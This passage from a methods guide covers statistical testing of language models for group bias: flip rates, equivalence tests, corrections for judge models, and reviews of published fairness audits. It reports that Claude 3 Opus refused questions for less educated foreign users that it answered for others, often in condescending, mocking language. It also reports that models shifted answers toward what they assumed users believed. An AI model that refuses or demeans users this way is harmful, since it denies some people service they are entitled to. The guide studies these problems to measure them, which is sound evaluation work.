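The average is over both versions, and each version's run-to-run flip rate is 2p(1 − p), where p is its probability of a referral. Suppose a cue raises that probability from 30% to 40%. The run-to-run flip rates are then 42% and 48%, which average 45%. The expected flip rate between the versions is 46%, only one point above that average, even though the probability of a referral rose by 10 points. A tester who measured the run-to-run flip rate only in the second version would compare 46% with 48% and might conclude that changing the cue made the model more consistent.

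For decisions, the tester should therefore compare the two directions of change. McNemar's test does this. If b items change one way and c the other, the version in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) computes

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and switches to an exact calculation when b + c is below 25. With 21 and 13 changes the result is 49/34, or about 1.4, well short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The same 200 essays that reveal the gap in grades are thus too few to establish it in passes and failures. A tester who has access to the grades should analyze them as well as the decisions.

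A tester also cannot borrow a noise level from another study, because noise varies with the question and the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran sixteen cases ten times each. Repeated runs of their main model gave different answers in 8.7% of comparisons overall, ranging from 2.2% on sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% on advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for such caution, so part of that noise may come from a vague question. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest rates.

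### Common errors in reading the result

The test with 20 essays found no significant gap, but its interval includes a loss of 3.7 points, so the result does not show that the grader treats both groups equally.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester chooses a margin, the largest acceptable gap, in advance and concludes that the versions are equivalent only if the whole 90% interval lies within it. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5%. With a margin of 2 points, the 20 essays are inconclusive because their interval runs from −0.9 to 3.3. The 200 essays with one run pass, with an interval of 0.5 to 1.9. Their gap is also significantly different from zero, so it is real but smaller than the margin. However, a margin of 2 points would be too generous for this school, where a gap of 1.2 points already means eight more students in 200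 fail.

Young and Matthews' main results show how much the margin matters. They gave 17 models, some in several setups, the same cases with patients of four races and two sexes, and compared each patient with a White man. All 574 differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within one point on the ten-point scale, a margin they call generous. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero even within a quarter of a point. In 9 of 238 comparisons, however, they could not rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points in how often the model offered opioids. The study is therefore good evidence of equal pain ratings on these cases, but weaker evidence of equal treatment.

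#### Testing many groups

At the 5% level, 20 independent tests of a perfectly fair model have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" gap. Two corrections are common. Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and counts the k smallest p-values as significant. With four p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2, only the first is significant under Holm's method, while the first three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg.

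Whether a gap counts as significant also depends on which comparisons the tester corrects together. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, of which 25 had p-values below 0.05. None remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction over the whole study. When they applied Holm's method separately to each set of seven comparisons, six remained significant, all showing higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. A tester should choose these sets before seeing the data and be cautious about results close to the 0.05 threshold. One of Young and Matthews' corrected p-values moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim analyses of identical data because the software had drawn new random numbers. They then changed the method to make it stable.

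#### Gaps that cancel

Suppose a label lowers the scores of 100 argumentative essays by 3 points each and raises the scores of 100 personal stories by 3 points each. The mean gap is zero, yet the grader treats every student differently because of the label. Repeated runs can reveal this. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 4 and five runs per version, the paired gaps would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 from noise alone, but here it would be about 3.9. The tester should then look at the gap by type of essay.

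The same applies to scores that combine different tasks. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) rated models' fairness from 0 to 1 on twelve sets of tasks and combined the ratings into one score, with more weight on tasks where bias does more harm. GPT-4.1's ratings ranged from 0.10 on a mental health task to 0.77 on movie recommendations, so its overall score of 47.5 out of 100 is a poor guide to its fairness on either task.

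#### Outcomes with no room to move

If a grader gives nearly every essay full marks, the grades of two groups cannot differ much, even if the grader would treat them differently on harder material. In 9 of the 17 setups that Young and Matthews ran on the clinician's cases, the model offered the White male patient an opioid at least 95% of the time, so it could not have offered one much more often to any other patient. On each of their six other cases, one small model gave every patient the same pain rating. Before the main test, a tester should check that outcomes are spread out and should include borderline cases.

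#### Small groups and combined identities

Bias against Black women can differ from the sum of bias against Black people and bias against women, so testers often want results for such combinations. In a counterfactual test, the tester can attach any identity to all 200 essays, so even small groups get a full sample. But measuring the additional effect of the combination means comparing two gaps, which raises the standard error in the worked example from 0.4 to about 0.57. Restoring the original precision takes twice as many essays.

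Gaps are harder to measure in real students' work because the tester can't assign the students' identities. If only eight of 200 essays come from Black girls who are learning English, and grades have a standard deviation of 10, the 95% interval for that group's average is about seven points either way. The report should say that this sample is too small to rule out a gap.

### Rewording and translation

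Models also react to changes in wording that should not matter. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, and paraphrasing a sentence of the question changed 14.1%. A tester who compared the gender swap only with repeated runs of the same question could mistake ordinary sensitivity to wording for sensitivity to gender.

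Yang and colleagues therefore measure how far the response to each question moves from the original when the new cue is present, and how far it moves after a harmless paraphrase. They then test whether the cue moves the response further on average. The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the cue does, because larger edits change more answers. When they increased the share of altered tokens from 5% to 60%, the rate at which the answer flipped on whether a patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%. They applied the method to an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to gender and writing style. Of 24 effects, 14 exceeded the noise from repeated sampling, but only 2 of those also exceeded the effect of paraphrasing.

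This comparison can show whether a model is especially sensitive to gender, but not whether one gender is worse off. Harmless paraphrases should shift answers in different directions, so that the shifts largely cancel over many questions, while a prejudiced response to a label shifts answers in the same direction. In another of Yang and colleagues' experiments, models read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman flipped only 0.7 percentage points more of the larger model's answers than paraphrasing did, but it lowered the odds the model gave to "professor" by about 40%. The signed gap is therefore the main evidence of unfairness, and the paraphrase baseline is a check on claims about flips. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may also be too strict, because some paraphrases change the meaning.

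Testers can also check whether a gap persists when they reword their own materials. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) had a language model write three new sets of prompt variants for nine concepts in a hiring task. The estimated gap in acceptance rates varied with a standard deviation of only 0.64 percentage points, and its direction never changed. Average gaps can therefore be stable even when individual answers are not, though this experiment tested only one model, at temperature zero. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) averages hiring gaps over four different instructions to the model and combines their standard errors as if independent. If the same résumés are used with all four instructions, the errors will tend to be correlated and the confidence interval may be too narrow. A bootstrap that resamples whole résumés, keeping each one's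 results under all four instructions together, avoids this problem.

Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) describes a study in which researchers asked several models 8,000 questions on 300 topics, paraphrased the questions, and translated them from English into Chinese, German and Japanese. Large models were fairly consistent, sometimes more so than people, but they were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on topics such as Thanksgiving. A model whose answers change with the wording can still give one group worse service on average, even if, as Jared Moore, who led the study, argued, it cannot be said to hold a biased view.

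A model may answer consistently across languages and still show different gaps between groups in each. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tests this directly by measuring how a person's described race, gender or religious appearance changes the priority that eleven models give an emergency call in English and in Mandarin, then correlating the changes across the two languages. A low correlation would mean that the same model can be biased differently in each. An audit in English is evidence only about English unless such a test shows that the system's gaps are similar in other languages. Translation can also add cues, such as a Spanish adjective that reveals the writer's gender when the English original does not.

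### Variability within groups and divergence between them

People from different groups may phrase the same question in many ways, so a tester can also compare whole distributions of responses. Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, define two measures for this. Subgroup sensitivity is the conditional entropy

H(Ŷ | X, t, g)

where Ŷ is the response, X the wording, t the task and g the group. Entropy measures unpredictability. For a yes-or-no answer it is 0 bits if the answer never changes and 1 bit if it is a coin toss. The second measure, cross-group divergence, is the distance between the response distributions of two groups:

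D(g, g′) = d(P(Ŷ | t, g), P(Ŷ | t, g′))

A simple choice for d is total variation, which for yes-or-no answers is just the difference between the shares of "yes".

Suppose students from two groups ask a help desk whether they qualify for a fee waiver, and each group has two common ways of asking. Group A gets a "yes" 90% of the time with either wording. Group B gets a "yes" 90% of the time with one wording and 50% with the other.

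| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy for each wording (bits) | 0.47 and 0.47 | 0.47 and 1.00 |
| Subgroup sensitivity (average) | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Overall share of "yes" | 90% | 70% |

The divergence is 0.20 by total variation and 0.05 by Jensen–Shannon, another measure that Zhong and colleagues use. Group B gets a different mix of answers, and its answers are less predictable.

The first measure, sensitivity, averages the entropy of each wording separately, so it captures run-to-run variation but not differences between wordings. If a third group always got "yes" with one wording and always "no" with the other, its sensitivity would be zero, even though its answers depended entirely on the wording. The second measure, divergence, doesn't show which group's answers are worse, so the tester has to check that separately. With few responses, divergence will also be above zero by chance,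 so a tester should compare it with the divergence between two random halves of the same group.

Zhong and colleagues tested a small model, OpenThinker2-7B, on predicting people's income from census data. They had another model rewrite each question as if a White or Black man or woman had asked it. OpenThinker2-7B had its highest sensitivity (0.28, against 0.04 to 0.11 for the other groups) and its lowest accuracy (60%, against 70% to 75%) on questions in the style attributed to Black women. But one rewritten question opens with "Hey girl" and spells education as "edumacation". The experiment shows that the model is unreliable on such caricatures, which may be weak evidence of how it answers real Black women.

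### Using a model as the judge

When a test compares the quality of responses, people can rarely read enough of them, so testers often have a language model judge them. The judge's errors then become part of the measured gap.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by its sensitivity, the share of good responses it accepts, and its specificity, the share of bad responses it rejects. The share of responses it accepts is

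observed share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In another invented example, 80% of a model's comments to Group A are useful, but only 70% of its comments to Group B are.

| Judge | Judged useful (A / B) | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
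| Makes no errors | 80% / 70% | 10 points |
| Accepts 90% of useful and 30% of useless comments | 78% / 72% | 6 points |
| The same, but accepts 50% of useless comments to Group B | 78% / 78% | None |

A judge that is equally inaccurate for both groups shrinks the measured gap. If the judge shares the model's bias, the measured gap can disappear. For example, the model might give Group B only a few grammar tips because they are learning English, and the judge might rate that as sufficient for such students. A judge can also create a gap by rejecting good responses to one group more often.

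The tester therefore needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each group separately. People have to rate a sample of responses to each group, and the tester applies the correction using that group's figures. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise allows for a judge whose error rates vary across the test set. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with the error rates in the second row of the table can require about 200 human-rated responses to narrow the interval for a single share to under 10 percentage points. Comparing two groups requires about that many for each group, and the interval for the gap will still be wider than the interval for a single share.

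A judge's scores can correlate highly with human ratings overall even if it takes half a point off every response to one group, so a high correlation does not rule out bias. *AccessEval* (2025), a benchmark of disability bias, reports correlations between 0.78 and 0.86 for three judges. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge's scores for 198 responses correlated at 0.56 with human ratings of how technical they were, and at 0.42 with ratings of helpfulness. Different judges may also disagree about the direction of a gap. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found that they could reach opposite and statistically significant conclusions from the same medical responses.

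Some precautions reduce these risks. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of another field that relies on model judges, recommends using a judge from a different model family, hiding the experimental condition from it, and presenting responses in random order. In a fairness test, hiding the condition means removing the identity cue from everything the judge sees, although a response that mentions the student's "first language" will still reveal it. Human raters shouldn't see the cue either, because they can share the same prejudice.

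Spelling and punctuation can also affect a judge's verdicts. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 3,822 responses to questions that invited a stereotype, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina. The judges decided whether each response sided with one person or with neither, before and after the researchers added typing errors, used informal spelling or removed punctuation. At a realistic level of errors, GPT-5.4 changed about 2% of its verdicts and Llama 3.1 8B changed up to 12%. Changes from neutral to biased outnumbered the reverse by as much as 120 to 1. This can affect tests that use learners' errors as a cue, because feedback often quotes the student's sentences. To check, the tester can have the judge rate a sample of responses twice, once as written and once with the quoted errors corrected, and see whether the scores change.

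## Answers and advice: accuracy, refusals and tone

Testing with factual questions avoids many of the problems with model judges, because a tester who already knows the right answer can count how often the model gives it to each user.

### Testing factual answers

The tester collects questions with agreed answers and sends them twice, each time with a different description of the user in front of every question. The two descriptions should differ only in the trait of interest. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to score. A run with no description is also useful, although, as with names, a drop in accuracy from that baseline may only reflect the presence of a description.

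Each response is right, wrong or a refusal, which here means any response that does not choose an answer. Accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right, does not distinguish errors from refusals. In this invented example, three users ask the same 1,000 questions:

| User | Right | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy | Accuracy when the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 80 | 20 | 90% | 92% |
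| B | 800 | 180 | 20 | 80% | 82% |
| C | 800 | 71 | 129 | 80% | 92% |

Users B and C have the same accuracy, but B gets 100 more wrong answers than A and may believe them. C mostly gets refusals, so C at least knows to look elsewhere. The last column can be misleading, because a model that refuses the hardest questions will look more accurate on the rest. A fairer comparison uses only the questions the model answered for both users.

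The tester should also count withheld answers, where the model refuses to answer a question for one user that it reliably gets right for another. A lack of knowledge can't explain these refusals. McNemar's test suits these comparisons too, since every user gets the same questions.

Tone usually needs a separate test, because a model that must reply with one of four options can't sound warm or rude. The tester can ask the same questions but let the model answer freely, then have people rate the replies against a written definition of, for example, condescension, without seeing the description of the user.

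### Three models from 2024

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, ran a test of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B. They used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Before each question, they placed a short first-person biography that indicated the user's education, command of English or country of origin. They ran the full experiment four times.

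One experiment used four biographies, a more and a less educated version of an American and of an Iranian. The hobbies and other details stayed the same when the education changed. The models' accuracy on SciQ was as follows:

| Model | No biography | American, more educated | Iranian, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |
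| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |

Neither trait alone lowered Claude's accuracy much. Claude was slightly more accurate for more educated Iranians than for more educated Americans, and 2.4 points less accurate for less educated Americans. For less educated Iranians, its accuracy fell by about 25 points. A tester who started with a more educated American and varied only one trait at a time would have missed nearly all of this drop. On TruthfulQA, the same biography lowered Claude's accuracy from 78.2% to 66.2%.

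In Llama's row, accuracy fell with every biography and was lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. Comparing a single group with only the no-biography baseline would therefore wrongly suggest prejudice against that group.

GPT-4 barely changed in this experiment, but its SciQ accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points with six other biographies of less educated people from the United States, Iran and China. It failed to answer about 6 questions in 100 correctly, instead of 4. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4 and Llama did worse for less educated users mainly on the questions designed to elicit a misconception. This fits the idea that models shift their answers toward what they assume the user believes.

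#### Refusals and condescension

Averaged over both sets of questions, the models refused to answer this often:

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

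Claude's refusals followed the same pattern as its accuracy, rising sharply only for users who were both foreign and less educated. Some refusals were apologetic. In one, Claude began, "I don't think I can provide a confident answer," and cited the background the user had shared, although it answered the same question correctly for a more educated user. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it refused questions on subjects such as nuclear power, anatomy, women's health and the September 11 attacks.

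Refusals probably explain a good part of Claude's drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by an average of about 11 points across the five less educated Iranian and Chinese biographies in the two experiments above, while refusals rose by about 7 points for less educated foreign users as a whole. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover slightly different sets of users, but it suggests that these users were often like user C in the invented example, and sometimes like user B.

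Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals and marked any condescending, patronizing or mocking language. They found it in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for more educated users and for the other two models. If the rate was the same for less educated foreign users, about 5% of all of Claude's responses to them contained such language.

Some of these responses imitated broken English or a rural American accent, and one included the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English". Claude seems to have taken the biography as a character to play, which could happen when a biography and a question arrive together with no explanation. That would not excuse giving a caricature to a user who wanted to know about biology, but it might make the problem easier to fix, for example by labeling the biography as information about the user.

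#### Are the biographies too artificial?

Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with a paragraph about their life, and many of these biographies were especially crude. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write some of them as someone who is "very uneducated and speaks poor English". They acknowledge that language models tend to produce caricatures when they imitate people.

One of their two defenses of the method is that ChatGPT's memory also puts facts about the user before a question, so the setup resembles something that millions of people use. This is only partly convincing. According to Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, the most common single memory in ChatGPT in 2024 was just the user's name. Memory can hold much more, but even a list of notes about a person's job and family is unlike a first-person account by someone with little schooling.

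The researchers' other defense is that they also used biographies written by real people, adapted from the web pages of PhD students, and found no systematic difference from the artificial ones. But PhD students are highly educated, and the largest drops were for less educated users, for whom the researchers could find no suitable real biographies, so the strongest result rests on artificial text. In these two experiments, Llama's SciQ score fell by at least 11 points with each of the ten biographies that a model had helped write, but did not fall with any of the six adapted from real ones. The style of the biographies may have affected Llama's performance more than the education they described, though in a further experiment other artificial biographies reduced its performance less.

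The real biographies give some evidence of a gap by country. Claude's accuracy was lower for educated Iranians than for educated Americans of the same gender, by 5 to 6 points on TruthfulQA and 2 to 4 points on SciQ. These are more cautious estimates of what an educated Iranian user might have experienced.

The small number of biographies is also a weakness. The 69.3% figure comes from a single biography. Claude scored about 80% on the same questions when given biographies of two other less educated Iranians, a man and a woman. Asking 1,000 questions makes each score precise, but it does little to predict the score for another biography. A tester who wants to draw conclusions about a group should write dozens of biographies, even if that leaves fewer questions for each.

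### Newer models and less fluent English

These three models are now old. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) is a better test of how recent models serve language learners, because it varies the wording of users' requests. The study started with writing tasks that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese, such as requests to summarize a text, draft a message or make up a story. A language model translated each request into several English versions with different levels of fluency, and the researchers gave a sample of 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models.

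The researchers measured fluency with a rubric for essays by learners of English. The rubric scores each of five dimensions from 1 to 4: content, organization, vocabulary, language use (mostly grammar) and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and formatting). Another model rated the quality of each response from 1 to 5. It was given a faithful translation of the original request, so it could judge whether the response gave the user what they wanted.

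A one-point increase on a dimension was associated with a response 0.04 to 0.14 points better. By comparison, making a model ten times larger improved responses by about 0.21 points. If the effect is the same at every step, going from the bottom to the top of the most important dimension would correspond to a response about 0.4 points better, roughly the same gain as making the model a hundred times larger.

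When a request had thin content, loose organization or a limited vocabulary, the models' response had similar weaknesses, though it did not repeat the user's misspellings or grammatical mistakes. This matters most to people who use a chatbot because they find it hard to write well in English. Someone who asks for help with a job application may get a letter with perfect spelling that is less persuasive than one a fluent writer would have received.

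Some of this gap may reflect how much less fluent users asked for rather than unfair treatment. "Content" in the rubric includes how fully the writer develops an idea, and a model can't use details that the user left out. Human raters gave 100 translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, so some information was lost. But missing information can't explain the whole gap, because mechanics had one of the larger effects, and a misplaced comma rarely removes anything the model needs. In a further comparison of requests with similar meanings, content, vocabulary and mechanics still had positive effects, while better grammar went with slightly worse responses.

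The study has other limits. The less fluent English came from a model imitating learners, only Chinese speakers' requests were included, and the judge's ratings correlated at 0.55 with people's ratings. The study also looked only at the first response. A user can ask again, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the extra effort is a burden fluent users don't have.

We also can't tell from these results whether a 2026 model still gives fewer correct facts to a less educated foreigner, since the models were never given a description of the user and the tasks had no answer key. As a partial comparison, models' accuracy fell by about 3 points when Yang rewrote reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English, as described earlier. That is much less than Claude's 26-point drop and similar to GPT-4's losses with some biographies.

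### OpenAI's study of user names

Unlike outside researchers, Eloundou and colleagues had access to the requests that ChatGPT's users really send. They took the first message of a stored conversation and had the model answer it again as if the user had a different name. They replayed only the first message because a different answer might have led the user to write something else next. The study covered six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview.

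A language model sorted the requests into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or creating a résumé. These tasks covered only about 30% of requests, so the researchers also tested a random sample of all requests. They used GPT-4o as the judge, which meant nobody had to read private conversations.

#### The net stereotype rate

One user asked ChatGPT for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. It sometimes suggested education projects and sometimes engineering ones. If a woman gets education projects and a man gets engineering ones, the difference looks like stereotyping, but it could also be chance.

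The researchers therefore counted two kinds of pair. In a forward case, the responses fit the stereotype, and in a reverse case, they are the other way round. The net stereotype rate is

net rate = forward rate − reverse rate

Suppose women get education projects with probability p and men with probability q. The forward rate is p(1 − q), because the woman has to get an education project and the man an engineering one. The reverse rate is q(1 − p). The net rate is the difference between them, which simplifies to p − q. If both probabilities are 50%, the forward and reverse rates are both 25%, so the net rate is zero. If p is 60% and q is 40%, the forward rate is 36% and the reverse rate is 16%, so the net rate is 20%.

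The researchers did not tell the judge which response had gone to which user. In an earlier version they did, and the judge classified almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, sometimes even after they had swapped the labels. Without the names, the judge had to pick the response that a stereotype would assign to a woman, which made it less likely to classify every difference as harmful.

#### What the study found

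On the random sample, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was higher for open-ended writing, exceeding 2% on stories for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, reverse cases were about a tenth as common as forward cases across tasks, so most of the stereotypes the judge found for that model were not due to chance.

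The judge, GPT-4o, also rated responses on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and tone, and its ratings showed no significant difference in quality by gender or race. This is good evidence against a large gap in everyday use, but weaker evidence about factual accuracy, because GPT-4o had no answer key and could have missed errors that a test like SciQ would catch.

Some small differences appeared. When GPT-4o compared responses to women and men, it picked the response to the woman as simpler 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In stories, the main character was slightly more likely to be female if the user had a female name. No single user could notice such a tendency, and people often disagreed with GPT-4o about which response was simpler.

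To check the judge, the researchers had people rate a sample of responses to public requests. The table shows how closely the judge's ratings followed the average human rating:

| What they rated | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 |
| Stereotypes in Black–White comparisons | 0.76 |
| Stereotypes in Asian–White comparisons | 0.75 |
| Stereotypes in Hispanic–White comparisons | 0.34 |
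| Simpler language | 0.48 |
| More technical terms | 0.67 |

The low rates for gender are therefore more trustworthy than those for race, and the Hispanic–White results are barely informative.

#### Names are a narrow cue

In 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of conversations. In the rest, it could infer things about the person only from other sources, such as their writing or the subject of their question. Names also signal some traits better than others, and a model may not make the association the tester intended, as GPT-5.2's guesses about users' race showed.

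Stereotype rates also depend on how a chatbot receives the user's name. The researchers tested names given through ChatGPT's memory and through custom instructions, a profile that users can write about themselves. Across the 66 tasks, rates were about twice as high with memory, although the same tasks ranked high in both cases. A test that used only custom instructions would have identified the tasks with the most stereotyping but underestimated the rates for users with memory.

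#### Later system cards

OpenAI has since added a version of this test to its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, including the card for GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the test works. The user gives a name, the model greets them, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o compares the responses to users with typically male and typically female names on more than 600 requests.

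OpenAI chose requests that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. It considers them about ten times as hard as those in ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the ordinary rate. A model that scored 3% on the test would be reported as 0.3%. The card charts this figure for each model but does not discuss the results.

Dividing by ten is questionable for newer models because OpenAI selected these requests for being unusually hard for GPT-4o mini. Another model might show its biases on different requests. It would then do well on this test, and the estimate of its bias in ordinary use would be too low. The test also leaves out race, dialect and education, and its judge is a 2024 model. It is most useful for checking whether a known problem has come back.

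In August 2026, OpenAI replaced the default model for people on ChatGPT's free plan. The card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no section on bias. It reports that the new GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult requests, but an average over all users can't show who benefited. If the error rate fell from 10% to 4% for one group and from 20% to 8% for another, both groups would see 60% fewer errors, but the second would still get twice as many as the first.

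### Salary and financial advice

Advice about money often has no single right answer, but it produces numbers that are easy to compare. The usual test gives the model the same job offer for different users and asks what salary each should request. The prompt should state the city, experience and qualifications. Otherwise the model might use a name to guess where the person lives, and a difference in local wages would look like bias.

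Eloundou and colleagues report that earlier work by Nghiem and colleagues found salary recommendations varied by up to 5% between groups. On an $80,000 offer, a 5% gap is $4,000 a year. If the user receives the lower salary and gets a 3% raise every year, the loss over ten years is about $46,000.

Tonneau and colleagues also included salary questions in their study of identity cues, in which the type of cue often changed which group got the better advice. A salary audit should therefore report the gap for each cue, in dollars and as a percentage.

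Differences in investment advice are harder to interpret. Suppose a chatbot advises John to put 70% of his savings in stocks and the rest in bonds, but advises Mary, who has the same age, income and plans, to put only 60% in stocks. With annual returns of 7% on stocks and 3% on bonds, and regular rebalancing, $10,000 would grow to about $54,300 for John and $48,400 for Mary in 30 years. But John takes more risk, and Mary could end up with more money after a bad decade for stocks.

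Nothing about their finances justifies the gap. A tester can check whether it comes from a stereotype by stating in the prompt how much risk each person is willing to take. If the gap then disappears, the model was probably guessing this from the name, and asking would have been better.

### Why the studies disagree

The results so far range from a loss of 26 points to almost nothing:

| Study | Cue | Task | Outcome | Result |
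|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Biography | Multiple-choice questions | Right answers | 26 points lower for one user of Claude 3 Opus; little change for GPT-4 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Fluency of the request | Writing | Quality from 1 to 5 | 0.04 to 0.14 points lower for each level of fluency |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Name | Real requests of all kinds | Stereotypes and quality | Stereotypes below 0.1%; no significant difference in quality |
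| Tonneau and colleagues | Several | Salary, medical and legal advice | Yes, no or a number | Direction of the gap depends on the cue |

These findings can all be correct because each test measures a different part of a model's behavior. The same model could ignore names, write weaker letters for people with limited English, and fail badly when a biography describes someone with little schooling.

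The choice of model alone can change the conclusion. With the same biography and the same science questions, Claude 3 Opus lost 26 points and GPT-4 lost less than one. The choice of task can matter as much. OpenAI's researchers found far more stereotyping in stories than in requests as a whole. Earlier studies of models' decisions about other people also conflict. Of those that Eloundou and colleagues review, one found that a model favored women, whose odds of a good outcome were about 34% higher, while another reported systematic discrimination against women and minorities.

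Different measures detect different kinds of unequal treatment. Counting correct answers wouldn't detect a patronizing tone. If a model gave vague answers to everyone from one country, measuring stereotypes wouldn't show it unless the vagueness itself fit a stereotype.

The studies also average over different people. Suppose a chatbot's accuracy falls by 20 points for users whose stored notes mention that they left school early, and that one user in a thousand has such a note. Average accuracy would fall by only 0.02 points, and a study of randomly chosen conversations would almost certainly miss the gap. To detect it, the tester has to include many more of these users than a random sample would, and report their results separately.

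## Student support: explanations, tutoring and help services

Students ask chatbots to explain things, check their work, find sources and advise them on courses and colleges. Equal support means something different for each task, so testers have to measure different outcomes.

Two students who know the same amount about a topic should get equally correct and equally deep explanations. In tutoring, the model usually replies to a student's own attempt at a problem, and students who make the same mistake should get the same amount of help, because a student who is given the answer loses the practice. A library inquiry often has a right answer, and a good reply may refer the student to a database or a person. A question such as where to apply has no single right answer, but students with the same grades and aims should hear about the same range of options.

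| Request | Main outcome | Also check |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Difficulty level and correctness | Whether it is complete |
| Tutoring turn | How much of the solution the reply reveals | Whether it identifies the mistake; tone |
| Library inquiry | Correctness and completeness | Referral; tone |
| Advising question | Which options the reply includes | Referral; costs, aid and deadlines; tone |

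Two studies of explanations measured their difficulty, which a program can calculate from the text.

### Explanations for labeled students

In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) asked nine models to teach students described by a single label, such as "female" or "low-income". They used 27 labels in six groups: race and ethnicity, sex and gender, disability, religion, national origin, and income. In one task, the model chose the best explanation for the student from ready-made ones at three or five levels of difficulty. In the other, it wrote its own explanation, and the researchers estimated its American school grade level with three readability formulas. Their collection of over 17,000 explanations ranged from news stories for learners of English to competition math.

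The model was prompted for the best explanation "for the student's experience and prior knowledge" but was given no information about either, so it could only guess from the label or ignore that part of the request.

#### Two bias scores

Weissburg and colleagues summarized the results with two scores. Let F(m, s) be the average level that model m gives to students with label s. They first standardize it within the label's group:

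Z(m, s) = [F(m, s) − group mean] / group standard deviation

The scores are then

Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) = average of |Z| over the labels in the group

Maximum Difference Bias (MDB) = largest Z − smallest Z

In this invented example, three models write explanations for students with low, middle and high incomes. Model A's explanations have a mean level of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.63. Its explanations for low-income students have a level of 8, so their Z-score is (8 − 10) / 1.63, or −1.22.

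| Model | Grade level (low / middle / high) | Z | MAB | MDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 10 / 12 | −1.22 / 0 / 1.22 | 0.82 | 2.45 |
| B | 12 / 10 / 8 | 1.22 / 0 / −1.22 | 0.82 | 2.45 |
| C | 9.9 / 10 / 10.1 | −1.22 / 0 / 1.22 | 0.82 | 2.45 |

All three models get the same scores, although A favors the rich, B favors the poor and C barely distinguishes between them. Neither score shows the direction of the gap, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's averages removes its size. In a group with only two labels, any gap gives an MAB of 1 and an MDB of 2. Weissburg and colleagues list the underlying means and standard deviations in an appendix. A tester should report the signed gap, in grade levels, first and treat these scores as a supplement.

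#### What the models did

Bias on these scores was highest for income (tied with disability on MDB) and lowest for sex and race. Because of how the scores work, this ranking is weak evidence about the raw gaps, but two later studies that report raw gaps also found large differences by income.

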